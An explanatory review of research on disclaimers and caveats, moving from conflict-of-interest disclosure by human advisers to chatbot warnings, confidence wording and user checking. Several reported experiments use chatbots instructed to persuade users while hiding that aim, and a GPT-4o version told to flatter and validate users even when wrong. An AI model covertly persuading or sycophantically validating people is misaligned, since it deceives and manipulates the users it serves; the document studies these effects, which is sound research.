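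A second experiment in the dissertation avoided this problem by using the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which averaged about $190,000. Each estimator had the same adviser for all four houses, and advisers wrote out the disclosure by hand. Advisers who were paid for high estimates privately valued the houses at about $203,000 or $204,000 on average, whether or not they had to disclose. They suggested $236,138 without disclosure and $255,394 with it. Estimators discounted the advice significantly more when they saw the disclosure, but their average estimate was still higher, at $229,605 compared with $221,209 without it. That difference was not significant, but their earnings fell significantly, from $1.37 to $0.87 per house.

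Estimators had no good way to work out the right discount, which depends on how honest the adviser is and how tempting the money is. People also find it hard to ignore a number once they've seen it. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a figure 50% too high or too low. Some read that the figure came from a person trying to push their answers up, some that the person was trying to push them down, and some that it was random. A fourth group read only that the source may have been trying to influence them, a warning about as vague as "ChatGPT can make mistakes". The figure strongly affected students' answers, and which warning they read made no significant difference. Every student saw some warning, though, so the experiment can't show how much worse they would have done without one.

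### Why advisers might exaggerate more

Cain and colleagues propose two causes. One is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers expect listeners to discount the advice and inflate it to compensate. Suppose an adviser wants the listener to estimate $20. If the adviser expects the listener to subtract $3, the best suggestion is $23. If a disclosure makes the adviser expect a discount of $6, the best suggestion rises to $26.

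The other is moral licence. Advisers who would normally feel guilty about misleading someone may feel less guilty after a disclosure, because the listener has had fair warning. This could happen even if the adviser expects the listener to ignore the warning.

The same researchers tested both causes in a later paper, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). According to a press release, *A study of house prices* (2010), they reported that people find manipulative advice more acceptable once the adviser has disclosed a conflict of interest.

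*Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, however, found in an experiment that advisers deceived listeners equally often with and without disclosure. Advisers did not expect disclosure to change listeners' reactions much, and they did not find deception more acceptable after disclosing.

Psychologists also use the term moral licensing more broadly, for the idea that people behave worse after doing something good. Evidence for this broader effect has weakened. Kuper and Bott, in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, note that earlier meta-analyses estimated it at above d = 0.30, but that several large replications found a much smaller effect or none. The results with coins and houses don't depend on the broader effect, since strategic exaggeration could also produce them.

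### Less trust but more compliance

Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) describes six experiments in which one person advised another on which of two lotteries to enter. The first involved 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh, and the prizes were gift cards, snacks and drinks. Choosers could see every prize in this experiment and four of the others. In a pre-test, 98% of people preferred lottery A.

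Most advisers in the first experiment got a prize draw of their own only if the chooser picked lottery B. Some had to disclose this in writing, and choosers made their decision while the adviser watched. Among choosers whose adviser recommended B, 53% took it without disclosure and 81% with it. Yet those who saw the disclosure trusted the advice less, rating it 2.86 out of 5 compared with 3.35. They also felt more uncomfortable about turning it down.

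Sah and colleagues call this pressure the panhandler effect, after the difficulty of refusing a beggar face to face. "I get a prize if you choose B" is meant as a warning, but it can sound like a request. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) describes a second source of pressure, the worry that rejecting advice will look like an accusation of bias.

*The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023), a review, describes a field experiment on a ferry in which both pressures appeared. After a short survey, a man offered more than 250 passengers either $5 or a lottery ticket worth less than that on average. When he made no recommendation, 8% chose the lottery. When he recommended it, 20% did. When he added that he would get a bonus if they chose it, 42% did, although they trusted him less.

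Two of the lottery experiments tested ways to reduce the pressure. The table shows the choosers who knew about the conflict and whose adviser recommended the worse lottery.

| How the chooser learned of the conflict and decided | Took the worse lottery |
|---|---|
| **Experiment 4** | |
| Adviser disclosed it | 92% |
| Researchers disclosed it, and the adviser knew | 72% |
| Researchers disclosed it, and the adviser did not know | 47% |
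| **Experiment 5** | |
| Adviser disclosed it and watched the decision | 88% |
| Same choosers, after a chance to change their minds in private | 50% |
| Adviser disclosed it but left before the decision | 59% |

In experiment 4, trust was about equally low in all three groups, so the differences in behaviour probably came from social pressure. Privacy reduced that pressure but didn't remove it. In experiment 5, 59% of choosers who decided in private took the worse lottery with disclosure, compared with 15% without it. The adviser would still find out their choice a few days later from whether a voucher arrived.

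These experiments provide little evidence that disclosure made the advisers bolder. Four compared advisers who disclosed with advisers who didn't, and the share recommending the worse lottery never differed significantly. In one, 64% recommended it with disclosure and 76% without. In the other three, more than three-quarters recommended it even without disclosure, which left little room for an increase.

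The first experiment found one hint of moral licence. Advisers whose chooser took lottery B could then pick either lottery for themselves, and 62% of those who had disclosed their conflict picked the better one, compared with 33% of those who had not. Sah and colleagues suggest that the advisers who had not disclosed took the worse lottery to persuade themselves that they hadn't misled anyone. The second experiment found a smaller, non-significant difference in the same direction.

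Disclosure can also increase compliance by increasing trust. In an experiment that Sah describes in the 2023 review, about 450 men watched videos of an actor playing a surgeon who explained two treatments for prostate cancer. When the surgeon added that he was biased towards surgery and knew more about it, 74% chose surgery, compared with 65% when he did not. The men who heard the disclosure also trusted his expertise more. A competence disclaimer such as "I'm not a doctor" is unlikely to have this effect, because it points to a lack of the training that a surgeon's bias implies.

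### When disclosure makes advice better

The finding that advisers exaggerate more after disclosure has held up in some later experiments. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in FORRT's online record of replications, lists one direct replication, by Sah in 2019, and classes it as successful. Advisers again gave more biased advice about house prices when they had to disclose. As in the original study, there was little or no sign that disclosure made estimators' guesses higher or less accurate, but estimators earned less with disclosure when Sah pooled the two studies.

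Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, found the same pattern with another task. Advisers knew how many dots in a large grid were filled, and earned more if the person they advised guessed too high. Their advice was too high by an average of 29 dots without disclosure and 92 with it. The guesses were too high by 14 dots without disclosure and 100 with it.

But the result reversed when advisers could refuse the conflict. In a second experiment, advisers chose between being paid for an accurate guess and being paid more for a high one. When they did not have to disclose their choice, 63% accepted the conflict, compared with 33% when they did. Average advice was too high by 62 dots without disclosure and by 8 with it, and the people they advised earned $0.71 without disclosure and $1.73 with it. Most of the advisers who turned down the conflict gave ethical reasons.

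Professional norms also affect how advisers respond to disclosure. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure tended to increase bias when ordinary participants played financial advisers, but to reduce it when they played medical ones. Among real financial and medical professionals, it typically reduced bias. Sah argues that disclosing a conflict reminds advisers of what people in their role should do, and most people expect a doctor to put patients first. These results seriously limit how far we can generalise from experiments in which students were paid to inflate the value of a jar.

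Robertson (2010), in *Biased Advice*, repeated the estimators' half of the coin experiment online, using simulated advice based on the original averages. Measured against what well-informed advisers privately thought, estimators' errors averaged $4.85 without disclosure. They averaged $6.49 when estimators saw a disclosure and the more inflated advice that had accompanied it in the original experiment. In further conditions, Robertson found that disclosure may help when the adviser has little more expertise than the listener, and that it improved people's estimates when they could also get unbiased advice. Disclosure could do harm when an adviser with a conflict of interest gave unbiased advice anyway, because people then discounted good advice.

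Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that laboratory experiments on disclosure have produced mixed results. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make the adviser's lying unrealistically obvious. That is a fair criticism of some favourable results, but it doesn't explain why real professionals gave less biased advice after disclosing a conflict.

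### From human advisers to chatbots

A language model earns no fee when someone follows its advice about a stiff neck, so a disclaimer about its competence doesn't reveal a conflict of interest. A chatbot instructed to persuade the user would have something closer to a conflict to disclose. Of the effects of disclosure by human advisers, the pressure to comply probably carries over least to chatbots, because people usually read a chatbot's reply alone and no one loses a bonus if they ignore it.

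The effect on advisers could carry over to AI through the developers, who decide what a model may say. A team might approve a detailed answer about drug doses with a caveat attached, but reject the same answer without one. They might feel that the caveat had met their duty to the user, as moral licence would predict. Or the company might calculate that the caveat lowers its legal risk. Sah notes in the 2023 review that disclosure appeals to human advisers partly because it may free them from responsibility, guilt or liability.

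The idea that developers allow riskier answers because a disclaimer comes with them remains a hypothesis. OpenAI's 2025 rules for its models come close to it in one respect, since the company expected mistakes to do less damage if the model expressed uncertainty. But that doesn't show that the company allowed riskier answers as a result. The models in the mental health audit gave detailed advice, usually without a competence disclaimer. This suggests that developers don't need a disclaimer in every reply before they allow such advice, though fixed notices and terms of use might reassure them in the same way.

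A developer could test whether caveats make developers bolder by asking its safety reviewers to approve or reject draft answers, with a caveat added to a random half. If they do, reviewers should approve the answers with caveats more often.

A language model might show a similar effect, because each word it writes depends on the words before it. After writing "I'm not a doctor", it might give more specific or riskier advice than it otherwise would. The replies in *MedPRESS* that warned patients and then gave them permission fit this idea, but that test did not vary whether a reply began with a warning. Researchers could test this directly by supplying the first sentence of the reply, with or without a disclaimer, and comparing the advice that follows.

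Disclosure might also push developers towards safer answers, as it did for the advisers who could refuse a conflict of interest. A company that had to publish how often its chatbot gets drug doses wrong would have a reason to reduce those errors. A notice that the chatbot can make mistakes creates much less pressure, because every competitor can truthfully post the same notice.

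## Whether the caveat tells the reader anything new

Experiments on caveats may disagree partly because some of the caveats were more informative than others. Most chatbot users presumably know that chatbots can make mistakes, so a reminder gives them no reason to treat an answer differently. A caveat with information they lacked might change what they do. If this explanation is right, making a familiar warning larger or placing it better should have little effect.

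### When a caveat is evidence about an answer

How much a caveat should lower a reader's confidence depends on how often it appears with right answers and how often with wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers and 80 of them are right. If it adds "I may be wrong" to half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, the caveat appears on 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones. An answer with the caveat still has an 80% chance of being right, so the caveat should not change the reader's confidence in it.

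Now suppose the chatbot adds the caveat to 20% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The caveat then appears on 16 right answers and 16 wrong ones, and an answer that has it is only 50% likely to be right. Bayes' rule gives the general result:

odds that an answer with the caveat is right = overall odds of a right answer × (share of right answers with the caveat / share of wrong answers with the caveat)

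In this example the overall odds are 80 to 20, or 4. The ratio in brackets is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and 4 × 0.25 gives odds of 1, which is a 50% chance.

Because only the ratio matters, a rare caveat can be as informative as a common one. A caveat added to 1% of right answers and 4% of wrong ones would also lower the chance that an answer is right to 50%. But a caveat that appears on almost every answer can't be very informative. In the audit by Flathers and colleagues, one model put a competence disclaimer in 91% of its replies. If 80 of 100 replies were right and all 20 wrong ones had the disclaimer, 71 right ones would have it too, so 78% of the replies with a disclaimer would be right. Even with this best possible placement, the disclaimer would lower a reader's confidence by only two percentage points.

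A fixed notice under every answer has a ratio of exactly 1, but it can still inform someone who overrates the system as a whole. A person who believed that 95% of a chatbot's answers were right might lower that figure to 80% after reading the notice, and then have reason to doubt every answer a little more. The notice would give no such reason to someone who already put the figure at 80%, or to the first person on a second reading.

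Readers have to guess how a chatbot uses its caveats. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, many people took a randomly placed "I'm not sure, but" as a sign that the system was having trouble with the question. A random caveat can therefore change people's behaviour because they believe it is informative, at least until they notice that it is random.

### What the chatbot is and what it is trying to do

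*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared a notice that repeated what people already knew with one that gave them new information. In July 2026, 1,500 adults in the United Kingdom each rated their support for one of 60 policies from 0 to 100, talked with a chatbot for two to six rounds, and rated the policy again. The researchers instructed the chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, to argue for the policy with facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade anyone.

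A control group saw no notice. Another group saw an identity label modelled on the requirements of Article 50. It consisted of a card before the chat, saying they were about to talk to an AI chatbot and not a person, and a banner during the chat. The remaining participants saw the same card with a disclosure of intent added. The disclosure said that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and not to reveal this, named the position it would argue for, described its method and quoted the instructions. Their banner also said that the chatbot was there to change their opinion.

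| | No notice | Identity label | Identity label and intent disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift towards the policy (points) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Knew afterwards that they had talked to an AI | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Openly disagreed with the chatbot during the chat | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |

The identity label made no detectable difference to the chatbot's influence. The researchers also ran an equivalence test to check whether the data ruled out every effect large enough to matter, a threshold they had set in advance at 3.7 points in either direction (d = 0.15). After adjusting for people's initial attitudes, they estimated the label's effect at 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −1.97 to 2.08. (The test uses a 90% interval because it combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level.) The label might have raised or lowered the chatbot's influence by about a sixth, but not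 by much more. This is far stronger evidence of little or no effect than Kıyak and colleagues' trial of medical students provides.

The label gave most people no new information. Almost everyone in the control group, which saw no label, also knew that they had been talking to an AI, and 29.5% of that group even falsely remembered a label. The people who were shown the label did notice it, since 97.8% of them remembered it.

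The intent disclosure reduced the chatbot's influence by about half, an estimated 6.8 points compared with no notice (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.2). Estimated influence fell for all 60 policies. People who saw the disclosure said they were more aware that the chatbot was trying to persuade them and had argued against it more in their heads. Only 79.1% of them remembered the disclosure afterwards, so its effect on people who took it in was probably larger than the average.

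The disclosure revealed both the chatbot's aim and its instructions to hide that aim, and the experiment can't separate their effects. People may have discounted the arguments because they knew the aim or because they disliked the instructions. The card with the disclosure was also longer and more alarming than the card with only the label. No group saw an equally long and alarming card without new information, so part of the effect might come from the card's tone.

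Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also tested only one model with one set of instructions, on policies they chose because people had changed their minds about them in an earlier study. The effect could fade as people get used to such notices. Participants had to stay for at least two rounds, whereas someone contacted by a real campaign could close the window as soon as they read the card.

The result fits the idea that a caveat needs to be informative, but it concerns a chatbot with an agenda. An ordinary assistant answering a question about a stiff neck usually doesn't have one, so disclosing its intent would tell the reader little.

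### When the information is new but makes no difference

A label can tell readers something new about who wrote a text and still have no measurable effect on how much the text persuades them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans each one of four short texts in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o had written all four in June 2024. Some people read that an expert AI model wrote the text, others read that a human policy expert did, and a third group saw no author label.

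The texts moved people's support by 9.74 points out of 100 on average. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The AI label also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the text was or whether they would share it.

Unlike the chatbot's users in the British experiment, many of these readers did not already know the source. In the group that saw no author, only 31% thought an AI had written the text, 39% thought a person had, and the rest were unsure. Of the people who saw the label, 94.6% believed it.

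Bayes' rule can explain this too. Learning that an AI wrote an argument should lower a reader's confidence only if the reader thinks AI-written arguments are worse than others. These readers may not have thought so, particularly as the label described the AI as an expert, and they could also judge the reasoning for themselves. A picture made by AI, however, is no evidence that the event in it happened, which may be why the identity labels tested by Wittenberg and colleagues lowered belief in misleading posts. So a caveat should lower readers' confidence only if it tells them something that is both new and relevant to whether the content is right.

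The average may also hide differences between readers. In an analysis by age, older people changed their views less after reading a text with the AI label than after reading one with the human label. Gallegos and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed a small overall effect, and that attitudes to AI may have changed since they collected their data in July 2024.

### A general warning that worked

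The results that fit this account least well come from Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. They found that a general warning could reduce an AI's influence even though the warning contained nothing about the particular conversation. In their two preregistered studies, Americans gave their opinion on a political topic, exchanged at least three messages with an AI instructed to change it, and gave their opinion again.

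The warning, a few sentences long, described AI models as sometimes inaccurate or unbalanced. It also explained that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate people, and that they may present only one side of an issue. So it combined a general warning about errors with information about what AI models can be used for. In the second study, some people also learned which side the AI would argue for in their own conversation.

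| | Participants | Change in the AI's influence (points out of 100) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: general warning | 1,992 in the study | −1.81 | −2.89 to −0.74 |
| Study 2: general warning | 1,216 in the study | −3.23 | −6.51 to 0.04 |
| Study 2: general warning with the AI's aim | same study | −3.50 | −6.93 to −0.06 |

The general warning worked on its own. Its effect was clear in the first study, on housing policy with GPT-4.1, and just missed statistical significance in the second, on 15 political topics with Grok 4.5. When Orchinik and Rand pooled the studies, the general warning reduced the AI's influence by 45.9% (95% confidence interval 33.4% to 58.4%). With the more specific warning included, the reduction was 48.1%.

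The proportion is less certain than these intervals suggest. Pooled as points instead of percentages, the reduction was 2.06, about a quarter of the 8.42 points that opinions in the control groups moved on average. Pooling points probably weights the topics differently from pooling percentages. Part of the movement in the control groups may also have had nothing to do with the AI, because it usually argued against people's starting position, and people who give an extreme answer once often give a milder one the next time. The comparison between people with and without the warning is still fair because they were randomly assigned.

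These studies are only weak evidence that new information doesn't matter. Adding the AI's actual aim made no significant difference (p = 0.86), but each estimate in the second study is uncertain by more than three points either way, so the added details could have had a moderate effect. They may also have been redundant, because people can usually tell within a message or two which side a chatbot is on. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite earlier work in which disclosure added little when the persuasive intent was already obvious.

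The general warning may also have worked because it told people something new about AI systems in general, which "ChatGPT can make mistakes" doesn't. Many people who know that chatbots make errors may never have considered that someone could instruct one to argue for one side and leave out the other. The two experiments on persuasive chatbots are consistent with this explanation. However, Orchinik and Rand did not measure what participants knew beforehand, and no group saw only the sentences about errors. The warning might have worked simply because it appeared right before the conversation and reminded people of something they already knew.

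General information about AI may not always be enough to reduce its influence. The source warning tested by Spearing and colleagues had no significant effect on an article's influence, though the groups were much smaller. Neither experiment with a persuasive chatbot tested whether people got better at telling good arguments from bad ones. The chatbots' facts may often have been correct, and a warning that halves the influence of correct facts isn't obviously an improvement.

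### Caveats about particular answers

A caveat on ordinary advice would be most useful if it told the reader that this answer, or this type of answer, is less reliable than the AI's other answers. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed experiments on how people deal with false statements by AI and concluded that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. They thought more specific information about where a system tends to fail was promising, but that the evidence for it was limited.

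Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested what would happen if a model's wording matched its confidence. They had 301 people read answers from three models to multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimate the chance that each answer was right. Some saw the models' ordinary explanations, while others saw explanations that opened with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". The researchers also calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

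The researchers measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones by calculating how often a randomly chosen right answer had a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.50 and perfect judgement gives 1.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| People, ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| People, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

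People who saw the ordinary explanations did little better than guessing at which answers were right, although the models had useful information about their own reliability. When the wording matched the models' confidence, people got a good part of that information. Their estimates also came closer to the models' real accuracy, with the average gap for GPT-3.5 falling from 26 to 15 percentage points. Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones, so a long answer might offset some of the doubt that a short caveat creates.

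Steyvers and colleagues showed each answer with wording that did not depend on the model's confidence, then kept only the ratings where the two happened to match, so no participant used a chatbot whose wording matched its confidence throughout. They also chose the cut-offs between "sure", "somewhat sure" and "not sure" that gave the best results. For GPT-3.5, the average over all the cut-offs they tried was 0.65 instead of 0.69, which is still better than with the ordinary explanations.

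Matched wording improved people's estimates, but it did not make their own answers more accurate when they worked through the multiple-choice questions with the model's help. They could recognise a doubtful answer but did not know enough to replace it. Accuracy did rise in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, where people could search the internet. Similarly, an informative caveat about a stiff neck is most useful to someone who can ask a doctor or look the advice up.

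#### What happens when the caveats are badly placed

The closest test of the calculation with 80% and 50% is an exploratory study, *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026). It used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece, such as "the pink spiral", and an AI has to pick it from 24 similar ones. The person can't see which piece the AI picked. The study's 210 participants read these exchanges and decided whether they would accept the AI's choice.

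With only the AI's usual message, people accepted 78% of its wrong choices and could not tell them from right ones. A precise description of the chosen piece lowered acceptance of wrong choices to 59%. When the researchers also added a statement of doubt to wrong choices only, that figure fell to about 35%, while acceptance of right choices hardly changed (79% without the statements of doubt and 74% with them).

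Real systems don't know exactly when they are wrong, so the researchers also placed the statements of doubt according to the model's own estimate of its uncertainty. Of the choices that received a statement this way, 69% were wrong. The statements lowered acceptance of the wrong choices from 57% to 41%, which was not a significant change, and of the right ones from 87% to 49%. Out of 100 choices with a statement of doubt, people would therefore accept about 11 fewer wrong ones and about 12 fewer right ones, which cancels out the benefit.

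The caveats did carry some information, since a choice with a caveat was more likely to be wrong than right. But people already had better evidence in the description of the piece, which had let them recognise most of the right choices, and they seem to have let the caveat override that evidence. The participants were judging recordings and could not ask the AI a question. In a real game, asking might have settled the matter.

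Today's models may not place or word their caveats much better. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, studied 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. To estimate a model's confidence in a statement, they asked it the same question repeatedly and counted how often the new answers contradicted the statement. They averaged these estimates for each phrase, such as "I think" or "it is likely that".

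The averages for different phrases were close together, so a reader could learn little from whether a model wrote "I think" or "probably". The phrases also changed meaning between subjects. When Liu and Cohan used GPT-5's phrases to predict its confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, their predictions were off by an average of 0.11 on the same type of question and 0.26 on a different type. The clearest difference was between sentences with such a phrase and sentences without one, which suggests that whether a model expresses doubt is more informative than how it does so. But a model can give the same wrong answer every time, so even a phrase that tracked confidence perfectly would miss some errors. The models also had instructions to use such phrases when uncertain, and may use them differently in everyday replies.

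#### Telling people where a system fails

A developer who knows which types of question a system often gets wrong can add a caveat to its answers on those, even if the system can't recognise its individual errors. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested such caveats with 225 people and three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. Each person judged 30 items without help, with suggestions from a simulated AI, or with the suggestions plus caveats on ten of the items. Those ten came in two groups of five, and the AI was right on 40% of one group and 20% of the other, compared with 19 of the remaining 20 items. A caveat on a hotel review might state that the AI was 20% accurate for that type of review.

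People who had the AI and the notes were significantly more accurate overall than people without help on reviews and birds, but neither the AI nor the notes significantly improved overall accuracy on the satellite images. Blanchard and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they cite the experiment as showing benefits in all three tasks. On items with notes, accuracy was significantly higher than with the AI alone for only one pair of woodpecker species. The AI's suggestions had misled people who could otherwise tell these birds apart, and the notes reversed this effect. Much of the overall gain came from items without a note, where people seemed to follow the AI more readily, perhaps because of how they interpreted the missing caveat.

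The hotel reviews show most clearly that people may not use even very informative caveats. Each review was either genuine or fake, so anyone who learned that the AI was right 20% of the time could be right 80% of the time by choosing the opposite answer. Yet the notes did not significantly improve accuracy on those reviews. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest gain, but it would probably have detected the gain if most people had reversed the AI's suggestions. Cabrera and colleagues think participants did not know what to do with the information.

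## Whether lower trust leads to different decisions

A caveat can lower people's opinion of a chatbot without changing what they do with its advice. In experiments by Spearing and colleagues, for example, a warning lowered trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce an article's influence. Disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent, however, did change people's views. A study that measures only trust can't show whether a caveat protects people from bad advice.

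### Warnings about a flattering chatbot

Ibrahim and colleagues tested for this gap with 2,610 people and a sycophantic chatbot, one that flatters users and agrees with them even when they are wrong. People first read descriptions of ambiguous disputes, such as excluding someone from a group, and took part only if something very similar had happened to them. They then discussed their own conflict over eight turns with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat whatever they had done as reasonable and morally acceptable.

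One group saw no banner. A second saw the label "This chatbot is AI, not human" above the chat. A third saw a banner identifying the chatbot as AI, with the warning "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The fourth saw the same warning plus a sentence about harm to people's relationships and well-being.

Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot and how far they had been in the right. They also rated whether they should apologise, do something to improve the situation or change something about themselves. The researchers combined these last three ratings into a measure of intention to make amends. The table shows each group's difference from the group without a banner as a standardised effect (d), with 95% confidence intervals in brackets for the last two rows.

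| | Identity label | Flattery warning | Flattery warning with harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | Not significant | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | Not significant | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | Not significant | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Feeling in the right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Intention to make amends | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

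Both flattery warnings made people trust the chatbot less, see it as less objective, and feel less inclined to use it again. Neither significantly affected how strongly people felt they were in the right or whether they intended to make amends.

The intervals rule out large effects on both outcomes, but not every effect the researchers considered meaningful. They planned to conclude that a banner made no meaningful difference only if its interval excluded an improvement of 0.15 or more. For intention to make amends, the identity label and the longer flattery warning met this standard, and the shorter one narrowly missed it. For feeling in the right, where a decrease is an improvement, neither warning met it.

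Whether the warnings reduced trust more than influence is less certain than Ibrahim and colleagues suggest. The estimated falls in how much people felt they were in the right (0.08 and 0.09) are not much smaller than the falls in perceived objectivity (0.11), and the researchers report no test of whether the falls differ. The evidence for a gap is better for people's intention to make amends, on which the longer warning had an estimated effect close to zero.

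Intention is also self-reported. Nobody recorded whether participants later apologised, so the experiment compares one set of ratings with another. Because every participant talked to the flattering chatbot, the experiment also can't show how much influence a warning could have removed. The researchers do cite earlier work in which such a chatbot made people less willing to repair a conflict.

Ibrahim and colleagues offer three explanations for why the banners had only a weak effect on the chatbot's influence. People may think about the warning when they judge the chatbot, while the flattery affects how they feel. This fits the finding that the banners barely changed how understood and cared for people felt. People may also accept that chatbots flatter users in general but doubt that the chatbot is flattering them. Finally, the banner may give people a false sense that they understand how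 the chatbot works. In other research, this false sense of understanding has made people rely on AI more.

The experiment did not test any of these explanations, and there may be a simpler one. The warning tells people that the chatbot might agree with them when they are wrong, but not whether they are wrong in this case. Someone who takes it seriously can't look up the answer online and would have to ask a friend or the other person in the dispute.

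### Four steps from doubt to a changed decision

Blanchard and colleagues separate four things that studies of AI errors often run together. The table applies them to the stiff-neck reply.

| Step | What the reader does | Why a caveat might not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | Suspects that the advice could be wrong | The reader skips the caveat or takes it as a formality |
| Attempted checking | Looks up neck exercises | Checking takes time, and the caveat doesn't say what to check |
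| Successful checking | Finds that one of the exercises is unsuitable | Other sources conflict or repeat the mistake |
| Changed decision | Leaves out that exercise | The reader still finds the chatbot more convincing |

People can skip steps. They may reject an answer without checking it, or think it needs checking and follow it anyway.

All 18 studies in the review's summary table examined whether people relied on the AI, but only six examined checking and only two examined doubt, so when a caveat fails to change decisions, researchers often can't tell which of these steps failed. Blanchard and colleagues also point out that a company may post a disclaimer while advertising its chatbot as reliable, which could suppress the doubt the disclaimer is supposed to create.

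### How much doubt a label creates

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of one chatbot answer about the care of a house plant, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, and the wrong dose was five times the correct starting dose. Most participants also saw an indication that the chatbot had high or low confidence in its answer. The researchers varied this confidence independently of whether the answer was right.

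People rated the accuracy of answers at 3.62 out of 5 when the chatbot's confidence was labelled low and 3.77 when it was labelled high, a small difference (d of about 0.16). They also rated wrong answers at 3.62 and right ones at 3.77, so the confidence label affected their ratings about as little as whether the answer was true.

Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the type of label no longer had a significant effect on trust. But someone deciding whether to try a neck exercise doesn't usually get that information. The experiment measured only opinions, so it can't show whether the small amount of doubt would have led anyone to check the answer.

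### From doubt to checking

In a separate survey of 1,000 American users by Warren and colleagues, 947 said they check what chatbots tell them at least some of the time but not always, 14 said they always do, and 39 said they never do.

Records of what people do suggest less checking than the survey does. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with help from a fictional AI. Four of the AI's answers included links to sources, and 189 of the participants never clicked on one. This doesn't contradict the survey, which covered every kind of checking over months or years of use. The participants also had little reason to check, since the questions were trivia and everyone received the same payment. Another 16 people, who explained their thoughts to a researcher while working on similar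 questions, clicked on sources much more often (63.8% compared with 25.8%).

A caveat doesn't reduce the effort of checking an answer. One of eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed said they would click on a source, but probably not if they were in a rush. The same person took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already verified the answer, so they wouldn't need to check it again.

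In Liao and Sundar's experiment, *Chat but Verify*, 477 people asked an AI health assistant a question and received false information. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy for treating cancer, according to the university's account (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). One group saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Two other groups had a button for checking whether evidence supported the answer, which was optional for one group and compulsory for the other. A fourth group had neither the icon nor the button.

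The icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those who could click it did. Some of them may have been more suspicious to begin with, so the button may explain only part of the drop. People also found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational, apparently because it seemed less like a machine. A friendly style therefore works against the warning icon. But the researchers measured credibility, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone would have chosen a different treatment.

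#### Who checks, and which answers

A caveat might help by leading people to check the answers most likely to be wrong. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) studied how people choose what to check when they can use any source they like. Their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. A chatbot answered three correctly and three incorrectly. Participants earned a small bonus for each correct answer and could click a button to open a web search. A browser extension recorded which sites they visited.

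Checking depended much more on the person than on the question. Eighty-two people visited websites other than AI tools for all six questions, while 63 did so for none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check. Whether the chatbot's answer was right or wrong made no significant difference to whether people checked it.

The experiment did not test caveats, but it suggests that a caveat could help by persuading people who never check answers to start, or by telling people who sometimes check which answers need it. The sample may overstate how much people check, because many potential participants left when they learned they had to install the extension.

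#### Replies in real conversations

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, looked for signs of doubt in real conversations that users had shared publicly or donated for research. A language model sorted users' replies to 368,644 answers that contained a checkable claim or recommendation. It labelled a reply "checking" if the user asked for evidence or confirmation, "challenging" if the user disputed the answer, and "accepting" if the user carried on. Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers.

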